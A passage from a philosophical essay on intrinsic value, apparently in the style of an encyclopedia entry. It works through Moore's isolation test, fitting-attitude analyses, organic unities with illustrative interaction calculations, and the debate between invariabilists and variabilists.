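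Apart from their objection, the definition needs the usual safeguard against double counting. The goodness of John and Jane both being pleased can be all the goodness in a world only if John's share of it isn't counted again as a separate good.

Chisholm replied to Bodanszky and Conee by changing the test. In his new version, the evaluator contemplates a state as such, without considering its circumstances or consequences, and asks what attitude towards it would be fitting, such as welcoming or regretting it. She no longer has to imagine a world with everything else removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version "intentional", a word philosophers use for the way thoughts and attitudes are directed at things.

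### What it means for an attitude to fit

Chisholm's second version belongs to an older tradition. Franz Brentano, C. D. Broad, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing all held, with various qualifications, that to call something intrinsically good is to say that some favourable attitude towards it is fitting. Philosophers now call this a fitting-attitude analysis. It has some support in ordinary language, since we often call good things "valuable", which seems to mean "worth valuing".

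Brand Blanshard objected that the analysis gets the explanation backwards. If we ask why it is fitting to value someone's happiness, the natural answer is that happiness is good. Goodness would then explain fittingness, so it couldn't consist in fittingness. Ewing replied that the same features explain both. A pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant, and fitting to value for the same reason. T. M. Scanlon calls this a "buck-passing" account, because it passes the explanation of why we should value a thing from its goodness to its other features.

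An evaluator can use the test without deciding whether intrinsic goodness explains fitting attitudes or the reverse. She needs only that the two always go together, so that she can look for one to find the other. She may also be able to use this link to recognise when to give no answer. Zimmerman uses it to support his claim that some states contain too little detail to have any intrinsic value. If a description is too vague for favour, disfavour or indifference to be fitting, she should describe the unit more fully.

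Krister Bykvist has argued that some good things, which he calls "solitary goods", can't have a fitting attitude attached to them. Suppose happiness is good and it is fitting to welcome it. Then it is good that there are happy egrets, and presumably also good that there are happy egrets and nobody to welcome them. But it doesn't seem plausible that welcoming this second state is fitting. If welcoming something requires it to be the case, no one can welcome this state, because a welcomer's existence would prevent it. If welcoming only requires believing that it is the case, the welcomer would have to believe something that her own existence disproves.

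One reply is to consider only attitudes that don't require the state to be real or the person to believe that it is. We can prefer a world of happy egrets to a world of miserable ones, even if neither contains anyone who could welcome it and we live in neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that defenders of the analysis may not want this restriction, because it excludes responses they have often relied on, such as promoting what is good and taking pleasure in it. The loss is small for someone who wants to rank outcomes, since preference is the attitude she needs. Nobody inside Moore's unseen world could welcome it either, but we can still apply the restricted test by comparing it with another world.

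The opposite objection is that it can be fitting to value something that isn't good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen imagine an evil demon who threatens you with severe suffering unless you value him for his own sake. You seem to have an excellent reason to value him, but he is not intrinsically good. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reason" problem.

Chisholm's wording provides part of an answer. The suffering would be a consequence of failing to value the demon, so someone who contemplates him without regard to consequences leaves it out and considers only an evil creature who deserves no admiration. However, we could describe the same creature as "a demon determined to punish anyone who doesn't value him". His determination is a feature of the demon himself, so we can't leave it out by contemplating him alone.

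The defender then has to distinguish a reason that shows the demon is worth valuing from a reason that only makes it useful to value him. Most people can see the difference in this case, just as they can see that a bribe to believe something is no evidence for it. But it is hard to explain the difference without saying that the right reasons are those that bear on how good the demon is, which uses the idea that the analysis was supposed to explain. This circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define goodness through fitting attitudes, but it matters much less to an evaluator who already understands "good" and only wants to check that threats and rewards haven't influenced her judgement.

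### When the test has failed

Some things can't exist alone, so we can't judge their value by imagining a world that contains nothing else. In an example that Dall'Agnol reports from Noah Lemos, "Peter is experiencing pleasure" could not be the only thing there is, because Peter must exist too, along with some desire of his and whatever is causing the pleasure. Dall'Agnol replies on Moore's behalf that the things with intrinsic value are often complex wholes, so we can isolate Peter together with everything his pleasure requires.

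This saves the test but changes what it measures. Dall'Agnol goes on to suppose that Peter is a pirate enjoying the murder of an innocent person. "Peter is experiencing pleasure" may look good when we leave out the murder, but the larger state looks terrible. The evaluator has to say which of the two she tested. If she adds things to the solitary world to make it possible, she can include them in the unit she tests, or she can use Chisholm's intentional version, which doesn't need a solitary world.

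Moore sometimes ignored this difficulty. In *The Ideal*, he argues against philosophers who say that everything good is good because it realises someone's "true self" by asking whether this property would have any value if it could exist alone. But a property needs something to have it, so it is hard to know what we are supposed to imagine. The test on pleasure without consciousness has the same weakness for anyone who doubts that unfelt pleasures are possible. Moore thought they were possible and probably common.

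The test also fails if the evaluator imagines herself in a world that is supposed to have no observer. She can check for this by asking whether she would still prefer the same world if both were equally pleasant to think about. The same check applies to Moore's world of pure pleasure. A reader who imagines living there is depressed by the thought of having no friends or music. But nobody in that world misses anything, so her dismay is not evidence against it, and a hedonist can fairly ask her to set it aside.

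When we try to imagine a thing alone, we may include other details without noticing. Broad thought that malice, such as John's pleasure in Mary's pain, is obviously bad in itself. Conee replies that it is hard, and perhaps psychologically impossible, to think about malice for long without thinking of what usually surrounds it. A painful episode has usually provoked it, and the malicious person is often in despair or troubled by misgivings. Malice is also a sign of bad character, and most of us find it unpleasant to think about. Conee doubts that malice still seems bad in itself once we discount these things.

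He doesn't claim to have refuted Broad, and many people will still find the malice bad. But an evaluator can use his list to remove the usual accompaniments one at a time, supposing first that John feels no despair, then that he has no misgivings, and so on. If her judgement softens at some step, she was partly judging the thing she just removed.

Dall'Agnol cites Ken O'Day's point that the test can't exclude the values its user already holds. A hedonist who isolates one thing after another will report that only pleasure is good. Dall'Agnol adds that a nihilist might prefer an empty universe to anything at all, while someone else might think it good for a stone to exist by itself. This failure is harder to correct than the others because each person has followed the instructions correctly.

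Moore called such judgements "intuitions", meaning only that they can't be proved, and he insisted that they can be false. He also said that if someone understood the question clearly and still thought all equally intense pleasures equally good, we couldn't prove her wrong. The test can only help people who hold their view because they have confused two questions, for instance whether a thing is good in itself and whether it is a necessary means to something good.

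An evaluator should give more weight to a result she didn't expect. Suppose a hedonist compares a drunkard's state of mind with that of someone admiring *King Lear*. She makes sure that the pleasures are equal, ignores the consequences, and finds to her surprise that she prefers the second. That is some evidence against her theory, because the theory can't have produced the preference. If she has no preference, as her theory predicts, the result gives someone who rejects hedonism little reason to change his mind.

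## Checking whether the parts of an outcome interact

After testing each unit alone, the evaluator has a list of values but doesn't know whether she can add them. Under Moore's principle of organic unities, she shouldn't assume that she can. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he considers some exceptions to simple addition certain. Two good things together, or a good thing and an indifferent one, can be worth immensely more than the sum of their values. Two bad things, or a bad thing and an indifferent one, can form a whole much worse than their sum. It also seems to him that indifferent things alone can make up something of great value. He claims only that it is possible for a bad thing to improve a good whole, or for two bad things to make something good.

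### Awareness of beauty

Moore illustrates the principle with the awareness of a beautiful object. He gives no figures, but suppose that awareness of a beautiful painting is worth 20 and the unseen painting is worth 1. If the values of the parts added up, awareness itself would have to be worth the other 19. Being aware of a blank wall would then also be worth about 19, unless the wall were bad enough to cancel it. Moore observes that many states of awareness have very little value, and that the object can't always explain this, since it may be as close to neutral as possible. So awareness must be worth much less than 19. If it is worth 1, then 18 of the 20 points belong to neither part.

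The argument requires awareness to have the same value whether a person is looking at the painting or the wall. Moore accepts this because he thinks that if a judgement of intrinsic value is true of one instance of a thing, it is true of every instance. Dancy, who thinks a part's own value can vary with context, could say that awareness is worth more when its object is beautiful.

The comparison also has to hold pleasure equal. People usually enjoy looking at paintings more than looking at walls, so a hedonist will say that the missing 18 points are pleasure. The evaluator should imagine someone who looks at the wall in such a good mood that he enjoys it just as much. If she still thinks the awareness of the painting is better, pleasure can't be the whole explanation. Moore adds that even if he is wrong about this example, it illustrates what he means by a whole that differs in value from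 the sum of its parts.

### Two paintings, or a painting and some music

In an example from Chisholm, contemplating a certain painting is slightly better than contemplating a certain piece of music, and a second painting is exactly like the first. Suppose someone is going to contemplate the second painting anyway. Chisholm thinks it would be better for her to add the music than the first painting, because it is better to combine different goods than similar ones. The first painting is better than the music on its own but worse when each is combined with the second painting, so the ranking depends on a part that both outcomes share, and separability fails.

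An evaluator may prefer two different paintings to two identical ones only because the second identical painting is a little dull, much as monotony might explain why a life of identical days seems worse. To check this, she can suppose that the viewer has forgotten the first painting and finds the second just as absorbing. If she no longer prefers the varied pair, the two identical paintings were not equally good to view, and she should lower the value of the second viewing. If she still prefers the varied pair, she has found an interaction.

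The same check applies to other cases. Schwarz likes cycling and likes listening to music, but doesn't like doing both at once. If this is because music drowns out the traffic, the combination adds danger or worry, which the evaluator can list as another part of the outcome with its own value.

Heathwood finds organic unities especially compelling in aesthetics, where adding an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Side effects can't easily explain this, since the patch improves the painting only through how it looks beside the rest. This is also the kind of case Moore thought doubtful, in which something bad improves a good whole. But a painting's beauty is not the same as its intrinsic value, so someone could accept this example and still think the intrinsic values of states can be added together.

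### A two-by-two check

Ross's two worlds contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness, and differ only in whether the virtuous or the vicious are happy. To measure the interaction, the evaluator assigns a value to each of the four kinds of life. The figures here are illustrative.

| Character | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of being happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 2 | +8 |
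| Vicious | −6 | −4 | −2 |

In the matched world, the virtuous person is happy and the vicious person is unhappy, so the total is 10 + (−4), or 6. In the mismatched world, it is 2 + (−6), or −4. By adding the values of the two lives, the evaluator assumes that the value of one doesn't depend on the other, so she is testing only whether character and happiness interact within a life.

If virtue and happiness didn't interact, happiness would make the same difference to both people. Instead, it adds 8 to the value of the virtuous person's life and subtracts 2 from the value of the vicious person's, so the interaction term is 8 − (−2), or 10. In full, this is 10 − 2 − (−6) + (−4) = 10. The matched world is also better than the mismatched one by 10, because both calculations use the same four figures with the same signs.

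For Fletcher's man who believes that he is admired, the interaction term was the value of the combination minus the values of its parts. Adding a fourth case, in which neither part is present and the value is 0, doesn't change the result. With real admiration, it is still 20 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 10. In Ross's example, each person is either virtuous or vicious and either happy or unhappy, so there is no case in which neither part is present, and the evaluator compares four complete lives instead.

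The sign of the interaction term depends on how she sets up the question. If she asks what difference unhappiness makes, she gets −10 instead of 10. She can use the sign to see which features go well together and the size to see how large her error would be if she ignored the combination.

Parts can interact without reversing the ranking. If the vicious and happy life were worth −1 instead of −6, happiness would add 3 to a vicious life and 8 to a virtuous one. The interaction term would be 5, but the happy life would be better in both cases. With the figures in the table, happiness improves the virtuous life and worsens the vicious one, so both additivity and separability fail.

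The sizes of the gain and loss matter when she doesn't know whether the person she could make happy is virtuous or vicious. Making him happy gains 8 if he is virtuous and loses 2 if he is vicious, so on average it is worth doing whenever the chance that he is virtuous is above 20 per cent.

### Recording the interaction once

According to Oliveira (2016), in *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value*, Ross listed four intrinsic goods: virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. The match between virtue and pleasure is thus a separate good on his list. Ross later called justice a "situational good", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross*. The figures in the table above already include whatever value the match has, so an evaluator who follows Ross would count that value twice if she added a bonus for the happy virtuous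 person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that, for Ross, people appeal to the separate goods on his list when they judge how good a state is overall, but do not deduce the answer from them.

She could try to remove the interaction by choosing a different unit. Oddie did this successfully in an earlier version of the case by replacing happiness with getting what one deserves. With the figures used here, getting what one deserves raises the value of the virtuous person's life by 8, from 2 to 10, and that of the vicious person's life by 2, from −6 to −4. Both effects are now positive, so the reversal is gone, but an interaction of 6 remains. If she uses happiness and desert as the two features and leaves out virtue, the interaction grows to 22.

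### What scale the check needs

The calculation makes sense only if differences in value have meaningful sizes, as differences in temperature do. It doesn't need a meaningful zero. If the evaluator adds 100 to all four figures, the additions cancel because two of the figures are added and two are subtracted. Doubling every figure doubles the interaction term but can't turn it into zero. Subtracting the values of two parts from the value of a whole does need a meaningful zero, such as the value of something neither good nor bad, because adding 100 to all three figures lowers the result by 100.

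An evaluator who can rank outcomes but can't measure how much better one is than another can still detect a reversal. If the happy life is better for the virtuous person and the unhappy life is better for the vicious person, the interaction term is the sum of those two improvements. Both are positive on any scale that preserves the ranking, so no such scale can remove the interaction.

A milder interaction may disappear if she changes the numbers but keeps the ranking. The lives in the table rank, from best to worst, virtuous and happy, virtuous and unhappy, vicious and unhappy, vicious and happy. With virtue and desert as the units, she can reproduce that order by giving virtue 2 points and desert 1, for totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The interaction of 6 remains only if the original figures measure real differences in value.

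When values multiply, taking logarithms can remove the interaction without changing the ranking of outcomes. Suppose a period of someone's life is worth the quality of each year times the number of years. At a quality of 1, two years are worth 2 and four years are worth 4. At a quality of 3, they are worth 6 and 12. The extra two years add 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the interaction term is 4. If an evaluator replaces each value with its logarithm, multiplication becomes addition. Doubling the number of years then adds the logarithm of 2 whatever their quality, so the interaction term is 0.

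This only works for positive values, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithms, so a stretch of misery would not fit on the new scale. She also can't make the values positive by adding a constant to each, since the shifted values would no longer follow a multiplicative pattern.

We can test which scale is right by looking at a choice that involves chance, which a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't let us do. Suppose someone must choose between a period worth 6 for certain and an even chance of one worth 2 or one worth 12. On the original scale, the gamble averages 7, so it is the better choice. On the logarithmic scale, it is only as good as a guaranteed period worth about 4.9, so it is the worse choice. If we should judge gambles by their average value, someone who thinks the gamble is better has a reason to use the original scale and to count the interaction as real.

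### Carlson's objection to Moore's definition

The philosopher Erik Carlson argues that measurement also creates a problem for Moore's definition of an organic unity. To say that a whole isn't worth the sum of its parts, we need to be able to add values. Carlson thinks this requires a scale that gives better things higher numbers and gives every combination the sum of its parts' numbers. But then if A is better than B, A together with C must be better than B together with C, a condition he calls "monotonicity".

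Chisholm's example violates it. On an additive scale, the first painting would have a higher number than the music, so adding the second painting's number to each would give the two paintings the higher total. But Chisholm judges a painting and the music to be the better pair, so no additive scale fits his judgements. Where an additive scale does exist, the value of every whole equals the sum of its parts' values. On this view, Moore's definition compares the whole with a sum that we can't meaningfully calculate in the cases he had in mind.

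Carlson suggests defining an organic unity as a whole that involves a violation of monotonicity. We could then identify one from rankings alone. Chisholm's pair would count as an organic unity, but a case where positive values multiply would not, because improving a part in that case always improves the whole.

Moore could reply that the evaluator might get her numbers from something other than combinations, for example by considering gambles and giving indifferent things a value of 0. She could then add the numbers for the two paintings and find that the pair is worth less than the sum. The sum would be meaningful even though it wouldn't be the value of the pair. Carlson's definition is safer for an evaluator who has only rankings, while Moore's is more informative for one who has numbers of this kind.

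### Why one pair of cases is not enough

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan calls these "contrast arguments". A famous one comes from James Rachels, who doubted that killing is morally worse than letting someone die. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. A second man enters the bathroom with the same plan, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem to behave equally badly. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and therefore can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

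Kagan thinks this conclusion depends on the assumption that moral factors add up, a mistake he calls "the additive fallacy". If killing always added the same amount of badness, then finding that it added none in the bathroom case would show that it adds none anywhere. But killing could make no difference in that case and a large difference in others.

A two-by-two table would include a second pair of cases. Suppose one doctor can save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs, and a doctor in another hospital can save five only by leaving a sixth to die. Many people think the killing is much worse. If we score the killing −80, the letting die −5, and what each man does in the bathroom −100, then killing is 75 points worse than letting die in the hospitals and no worse in the bathroom. Rachels's judgement about the bathroom can therefore be correct without settling the hospital cases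 or euthanasia.

His argument still refutes the claim that killing is always worse than letting die when everything else is equal. It would also establish his wider conclusion if he had a separate reason to think the factors don't interact. His opponents can make the same mistake in the other direction, by concluding from the hospital cases that the killing must have been worse in the bathroom too.

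The evaluator therefore has to vary the surroundings as well as the factor. With ten features there are 45 pairs to check, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. But checking pairs won't reveal every interaction. For instance, happiness might generally be good for the virtuous and bad for the vicious, but good for both when it comes from helping someone. An evaluator who has checked character and happiness only in lives without that feature would miss this exception.

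### The case against organic unities

In each of these examples we assumed that the parts have values of their own. Chisholm explained what happens to those values by distinguishing balance from defeat. A headache during a pleasant evening is an example of balance, because a bad part offsets some of the good and makes the evening worth less. A good part is defeated when the whole fails to reflect its value, which can happen without a bad part to offset it. Zimmerman uses "mitigation" for cases where the whole is still good but less good than the part, "nullification" where it is not good at all, and "inversion" where it is bad.

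Zimmerman doubts that we need the idea of defeat. His argument is about malicious pleasure, but we can also apply it to Ross's example. Perhaps "he is happy" is one of the states Zimmerman considers too vague to have any value. The smallest states with value would then be ones such as "he is vicious and happy". Such a state would have no parts with values that its own value could differ from, so it wouldn't be an organic unity.

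An evaluator who accepts this can keep the two-by-two table unchanged, because its four figures are values of complete lives. Happiness still makes a difference of +8 in one row and −2 in the other. But she has to give up the claim that a separate good, happiness, is present in all the happy lives.

Zimmerman defends this view against the isolation test, in which happiness looks good when we imagine it alone. He argues that we have imagined the wrong state, because when we picture someone who is just happy, we picture happiness that is neither deserved nor undeserved. That is more specific than "he is happy", and it can't be part of a vicious person's happiness, which is undeserved. So we can't infer anything from its value about the parts of the vicious person's life. In earlier work he used the term "virtual" intrinsic value to distinguish the value a part only seems to add to a whole from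 the value it actually has there.

This warning is useful even for people who believe in organic unities. An evaluator who values a part alone and then subtracts that value from the value of the whole may be subtracting the value of a different state from the one in the whole.

### Lemos's defence

Noah Lemos, who defends Moore's principle, objects that this misuses the isolation test, in which we were supposed to contemplate "John is pleased" by itself. If we refuse to value it because John's pleasure might be innocent or malicious, we are thinking about the larger states it could belong to. Zimmerman replies that he mentions those larger states only to make sure we have the right state in mind and haven't swapped it for John's being *just* pleased. His reply is fair, but he acknowledges that it doesn't prove that the vaguer state has no value.

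Lemos's stronger objection is that surely we should prefer "John is pleased" to "Jane is in pain", even if both are too vague to have any value on Zimmerman's view. This resembles Perrine's argument about Carla and Anita.

According to Zimmerman, we prefer that John be pleased for the sake of something more specific. John can't be pleased without being pleased to some degree, for some length of time and usually about something, and a state that includes these details has a value. On a simple hedonism, such a state is always good if it is pleasure and bad if it is pain, so we can prefer that John be pleased without giving that vague description a value of its own.

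This works for the hedonist, but less well for someone who thinks that malicious pleasure is bad. On her view the fuller state might be worse than Jane's pain, so her reason for preferring John's being pleased would have to be that most pleasures are innocent. Lemos would say that this changes the subject, since he is asking what attitude we should take to these two states when we contemplate only them. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that we can reasonably choose between options whose values we don't know, because states too vague to have a value don't have an unknown one.

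Defenders of organic unities can also point out that defeat is familiar from other subjects. In Lemos's example, a ball looks red to you, which gives you a reason to believe that it is red. You then learn that you have an eye disorder that makes green things look red. The ball's appearance is now no reason at all to believe that it is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. The goodness of a part might disappear in the same way when the part belongs to a certain whole.

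Zimmerman accepts the distinction but thinks it supports the more modest claim that the ball's appearance *would* have given you a reason if your eyes had been normal. Similarly, Broad and Hurka say that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have if they existed apart. Zimmerman finds nothing odd in that, but he does find it odd to add that the part is still good inside the bad whole, even though nothing about the situation is worth welcoming.

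### Compassion and the search for hidden parts

He admits that this approach doesn't suit every case, and compassion is a harder case for him. In Lemos's example, as Oliveira describes it, Jones is displeased that Smith is suffering. Jones's displeasure and Smith's suffering are each bad by themselves, but Lemos thinks that together they form something good. This would confirm the possibility Moore was most cautious about, that two bad things can make a good whole.

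We can't easily say that Jones's displeasure is too vague to have a value, because it seems right to regret his distress even when we know the reason for it. Zimmerman grants this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that compassion is good, which he actually rejects. He then suggests another part that could make up the difference, "experiencing an appropriate emotion". If the distress is worth −10 and its appropriateness is worth +14, the value of Jones's compassion is just their sum, 4.

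Ross had rejected this kind of solution. He argued that a whole may owe some of its value to how its elements are related, and that we can't fairly count their being related in that way as another element. Otherwise, we could turn any interaction term into a part just by naming it. Zimmerman thinks Ross's point is less clear for states than for objects, since a particular case of a relation might be part of a state. He has no argument that the values must balance in this way, but knows of no good reason to deny it.

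We can test a suggested part by looking for it in other cases. Grief at a funeral and joy at a wedding are also appropriate emotions. If adding the same +14, or an amount that varies regularly with the strength of the feeling, gives plausible totals there too, then appropriateness behaves like a part with its own value. But if the evaluator has to choose a new figure for each case to get the total she wants, she has only relabeled the interaction as a part.

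The same test applies to Chisholm's paintings. Contemplating a beautiful painting seems welcome whatever else the viewer contemplates, so the claim that this state is too vague to have value isn't convincing. The alternative is to count "experiencing variety" as a further good. Zimmerman suspects that one approach or the other will handle all the standard examples, including variety, beauty and courage, but he leaves the question open.

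### Imprecise values and what is at stake

Exact figures may be unrealistic, because in some cases there may be no precise fact about how good or bad a state is. Zimmerman suggests using ranges instead, which we can sum by adding the lower limits together and the upper limits together. Lemos objects that it isn't clear how to assign the ranges accurately. If we can't assign them even in principle, we can't calculate the sum of the parts' values, and Moore's warning not to equate the value of the whole with that sum is correct for an uninteresting reason. Zimmerman then restates the question as whether the value of a whole is always in some way proportionate to the values of its basic parts.

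The evaluator can still use ranges to check whether her result is secure. If each of the four lives in the table might be worth up to 2 points more or less than its stated value, the interaction term lies between 2 and 18, so she can be confident that the parts interact. If each value might be off by up to 3 points, the range runs from −2 to 22, which includes zero, so the parts might not interact at all.

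Zimmerman ends by doubting that the dispute over organic unities matters much in practice, because both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are. That is true of wholes the evaluator has already judged. But for a new combination she has only her earlier judgements, so she needs to know whether a value she found in one setting will carry over to another.

Heathwood says the dispute does matter to one group, people who believe that God created the best possible world. They have to explain why it contains so much that is bad. He describes how organic unities could help them. If a bad thing can be an essential part of a better whole, an all-powerful and benevolent God might reasonably include it. Even an all-powerful God couldn't remove the bad thing and keep the better whole, because the bad thing would be part of that whole and not merely a cause of it.

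## Deciding whether context changes the part or adds value to the whole

An evaluator who finds that two parts of an outcome interact must still decide whether to attribute the difference in value to the combination, as Moore does, or to a change in the value of one of the parts, as variabilists do.

Suppose John's pleasure would be worth 4 by itself, Mary's pain is worth −10, and the situation in which he enjoys her pain is worth −14. The separate values add up to −6, so the evaluator still has to account for the other −8.

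| Where the −8 goes | John's pleasure | Mary's pain | The combination itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the combination | +4 | −10 | −8 | −14 |
| To the pleasure | −4 | −10 | 0 | −14 |
| To the pain | +4 | −18 | 0 | −14 |

Moore would use the top row, and a variabilist would normally use the middle one. The arithmetic is equally consistent with the bottom row, odd as it looks, and with splitting the −8, for instance by making the pleasure worth 1 and the pain −15.

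A hedonist who thinks every pleasure is good will reject the total. On her view the situation is worth −6, so there is no further value to assign to the part or the whole. Fletcher argues in an article on hedonism and malicious pleasure that our intuitions about such pleasures might be misleading. So the choice between the rows arises only for people who trust the judgement that John's enjoyment makes things worse.

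### Value "as a whole" and value "on the whole"

Moore used two similar phrases for the figures in the top row. The value of John's enjoying Mary's pain "as a whole" is −8, the amount the combination adds to the values of its parts. Its value "on the whole" is −14, the sum of that amount and the values of the parts.

These two values can have opposite signs, as in deserved punishment. Suppose a crime is worth −20, the criminal's pain in prison is worth −6, and his suffering as he deserves is worth 10 as a whole. On the whole, the crime and its punishment are worth −20 − 6 + 10 = −16. The punishment improves matters, because the crime alone was worth −20. But the situation is still bad, and it would have been better had there been no crime, which is easy to miss if one hears only that deserved punishment is "good as a whole".

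On these figures, the pain is bad even though adding it raises the total by 4. A variabilist can reach the same total by saying that the pain itself is worth +4 because the criminal deserves it.

### Why the totals can always agree

In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka argues that the two approaches can always reach the same conclusions about the overall value of a state of affairs. In his later example, two states are worth 5 each alone but 15 together when a certain relation holds between them. A follower of Moore assigns the extra 5 to the combination, while a variabilist raises the value of one of the states from 5 to 10.

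In general, if the parts are worth *a* and *b* alone and the whole is worth *V*, Moore's follower assigns the combination a value of *V* − *a* − *b*, the interaction term. The variabilist adds the same amount to the value of one part or divides it between the two. Conversely, the sum of the variabilist's changes to the parts is the value that Moore's follower assigns to the combination. Judgements about how good a complete outcome is therefore cannot show that one approach is right and the other wrong.

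Moore had a separate reason for denying that context changes the value of the parts. He held the intrinsicality thesis, which says that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its non-relational properties. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, explains that Moore did not state this thesis outright until 1922, but it already guided *Principia Ethica*. If the thesis is right, Mary's pain can't alter the value of John's pleasure. It can affect the value of the larger state that contains them both, because the relation between them is internal to that state.

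Hurka thinks the thesis was a mistake because it makes no difference to the overall values and sometimes rules out the most plausible way of describing them. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) uses a looser sense of "intrinsic", in which a state's intrinsic value is the share of the world's goodness located in it, even if that share depends on the state's relations. Korsgaard's frying pan example is compatible with the same idea, and Hurka names her as a defender of the view that parts change value when they enter wholes.

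### Choosing by the attitude that fits

If the two approaches always give the same total, the evaluator needs another basis for choosing between them. Hurka considers how well each approach matches the way we respond to a case.

For deserved punishment, Hurka prefers Moore's approach. Saying that the criminal's pain has become purely good implies that we should simply be pleased about it. Hurka thinks the best response is more sombre, combining satisfaction that justice is being done with regret that someone is in pain. In Moore's figures, the satisfaction corresponds to the +10 for the justice and the regret to the −6 for the pain.

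A variabilist could try to account for the regret by leaving the pain at −6 and raising the value of the crime from −20 to −10, which keeps the total at −16. But this is a worse description, because punishing a murderer doesn't make the murder less terrible.

Hurka's test gives the opposite result for an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A man works to preserve Venice, and after his death the city survives because of his efforts. Parfit suggests that this makes the man's life better than if Venice had been destroyed. On Moore's approach, the extra value belongs to a whole made up of the man's activities, the city's later existence and the causal connection between them. Hurka replies that we think the man's life and activities are themselves better. If the extra value belonged only to the larger whole, it would not count toward how well his life had gone.

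Hurka also uses the example of whooping cranes. Some people may think that cranes have value, but that no number of them could make up for the absence of humanity and its achievements. If so, the total value of cranes must have a ceiling. Suppose that one crane is worth 1, a second adds ½, a third adds ¼, and so on, so that the total never reaches 2. To keep every crane at 1, Moore's follower has to give the group a negative value of its own, −½ for two cranes, −1¼ for three and about −8 for ten. Hurka finds this "hopelessly artificial" and would rather say that each crane is worth less the more cranes there are.

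The cranes also show that a part's value in its context can differ from its contributory value. Three cranes are worth 1¾ in total, so if they are equally valuable, each is worth about 0.58. But losing any one would lower the total by only ¼. An evaluator who valued each crane by how much its loss would lower the total would get ¾ for all three, less than half the correct figure.

The same test seems to favour the variabilist in the case of malicious pleasure. If John's pleasure were still worth 4, some part of us should be glad that he is enjoying himself. Zimmerman, who denies that "John is pleased" has any value, sees nothing to celebrate. His observation also supports the view that the pleasure has a value of −4. Deserved pain and malicious pleasure can therefore call for different treatment, even though both involve a familiar good or evil in an unusual setting.

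In some cases, Hurka sees no significant reason to prefer either description. One is John Stuart Mill's view that reading poetry adds value to a life only when the reader enjoys it, and that this kind of enjoyment is much better than bodily pleasure. An evaluator can say that the enjoyment makes the reading itself valuable, or that the reading is still worth nothing but its combination with enjoyment has additional value. Another case is a well-rounded life, where an evaluator can either count variety as a good or say that more of a given good is worth less when a person already has plenty of it compared with other goods.

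### Brown's argument for fixed values

In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, Brown argues that there is a general reason to keep the values of parts fixed. His model distinguishes a thing's value as a whole from its value as a part of something else. Let *p* be John's pleasure, *m* Mary's pain and *w* the two together. The argument has three steps.

1. Additivism: the value of *w* is the value of *p* as a part of *w* plus the value of *m* as a part of *w*.
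2. Invariabilism: *p* and *m* each have the same value as parts of *w* as they have when considered as wholes.
3. Therefore the value of *w* is the value of *p* alone plus the value of *m* alone.

The conclusion is atomism, which would make the value of *w* −6 instead of −14 on the figures above. Brown considers atomism absurd, so he concludes that either additivism or invariabilism must be false. Like Moore, he rejects additivism.

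Someone who gives up only invariabilism can still add the values of the parts. In the middle row of the table, for example, −4 and −10 add up to −14. But she loses the practical advantage of additivity, because she can't know which numbers to add until she has seen how the parts go together.

Brown objects that variable values are redundant. An evaluator who knows what John's pleasure is worth alone and what his enjoyment of Mary's pain is worth can compare an outcome that contains only the pleasure with one that contains the malicious enjoyment. The claim that the pleasure is worth −4 inside the larger state adds nothing to the comparison.

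Fletcher replies that Moore's view requires just as many values. In his example of the man who believes he is admired, an invariabilist who gives the man's pleasure one value and evaluates nothing else can't say that things are better when the belief is true. To say so, she has to assign a value to each of several larger states, one for each attitude the other person might have. A variabilist assigns the several values to the pleasure itself.

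Fletcher is right about the count. A variabilist could treat the pleasure's contributory value in each setting as its own value there and get the totals by addition, so each set of figures contains the same information. Brown can reply that anyone comparing outcomes needs the totals anyway, but needs a separate figure for the pleasure in each setting only to learn something about the pleasure itself. This is a good reason to call the extra figures redundant for ranking outcomes, but not for deciding whether to be glad about John's pleasure.

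Fletcher also objects that Moore's followers have to change what is being evaluated. Suppose we discover that a man in prison is innocent. We change our evaluation of his punishment, and we seem to be re-evaluating the same thing, the infliction of that pain on him. An invariabilist has to say that we were evaluating one larger state before the discovery and are evaluating a different one now. Fletcher suspects that this distorts the judgement it was supposed to explain.

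Moore's approach captures part of what we discover, that the pain was bad all along and that no justice made up for it. It fits less well with the thought that the punishment itself was worse than we had believed. Fletcher argues only that Brown has not shown invariabilism to be superior, and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

### Values and reasons

Brown's other argument is that fixed values preserve a necessary connection between values and reasons. Dancy accepts such a connection too, but he uses it to argue that intrinsic value can vary. The figures for John and Mary show how the connection could seem to support either side.

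Suppose we have a reason to bring about anything good and to prevent anything bad. John's pleasure is worth 4 on Moore's approach, yet no one who knows about Mary has any reason to give it to him, since it would lower the total from −10 to −14. This favours Dancy's approach, on which the pleasure is worth −4 in this setting, because that value matches the reason to prevent it.

The same reasoning applies to Mary's pain. If someone could end it and leave John enjoying something harmless worth 4 instead, the total would rise from −14 to 4, so the reason for ending the pain has a strength of 18. If each part's value must match the reason for removing it, the pleasure is worth −4 and the pain −18. Those add up to −22 instead of −14, because the evaluator has counted the −8 in both.

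The variabilist could give up the match for one of the two parts. Dancy, who also rejects additivity, might instead keep both figures and deny that they add up to the value of the whole. But the evaluator would then need a third kind of figure to record what each part contributes, which makes Brown's complaint about unnecessary values more serious.

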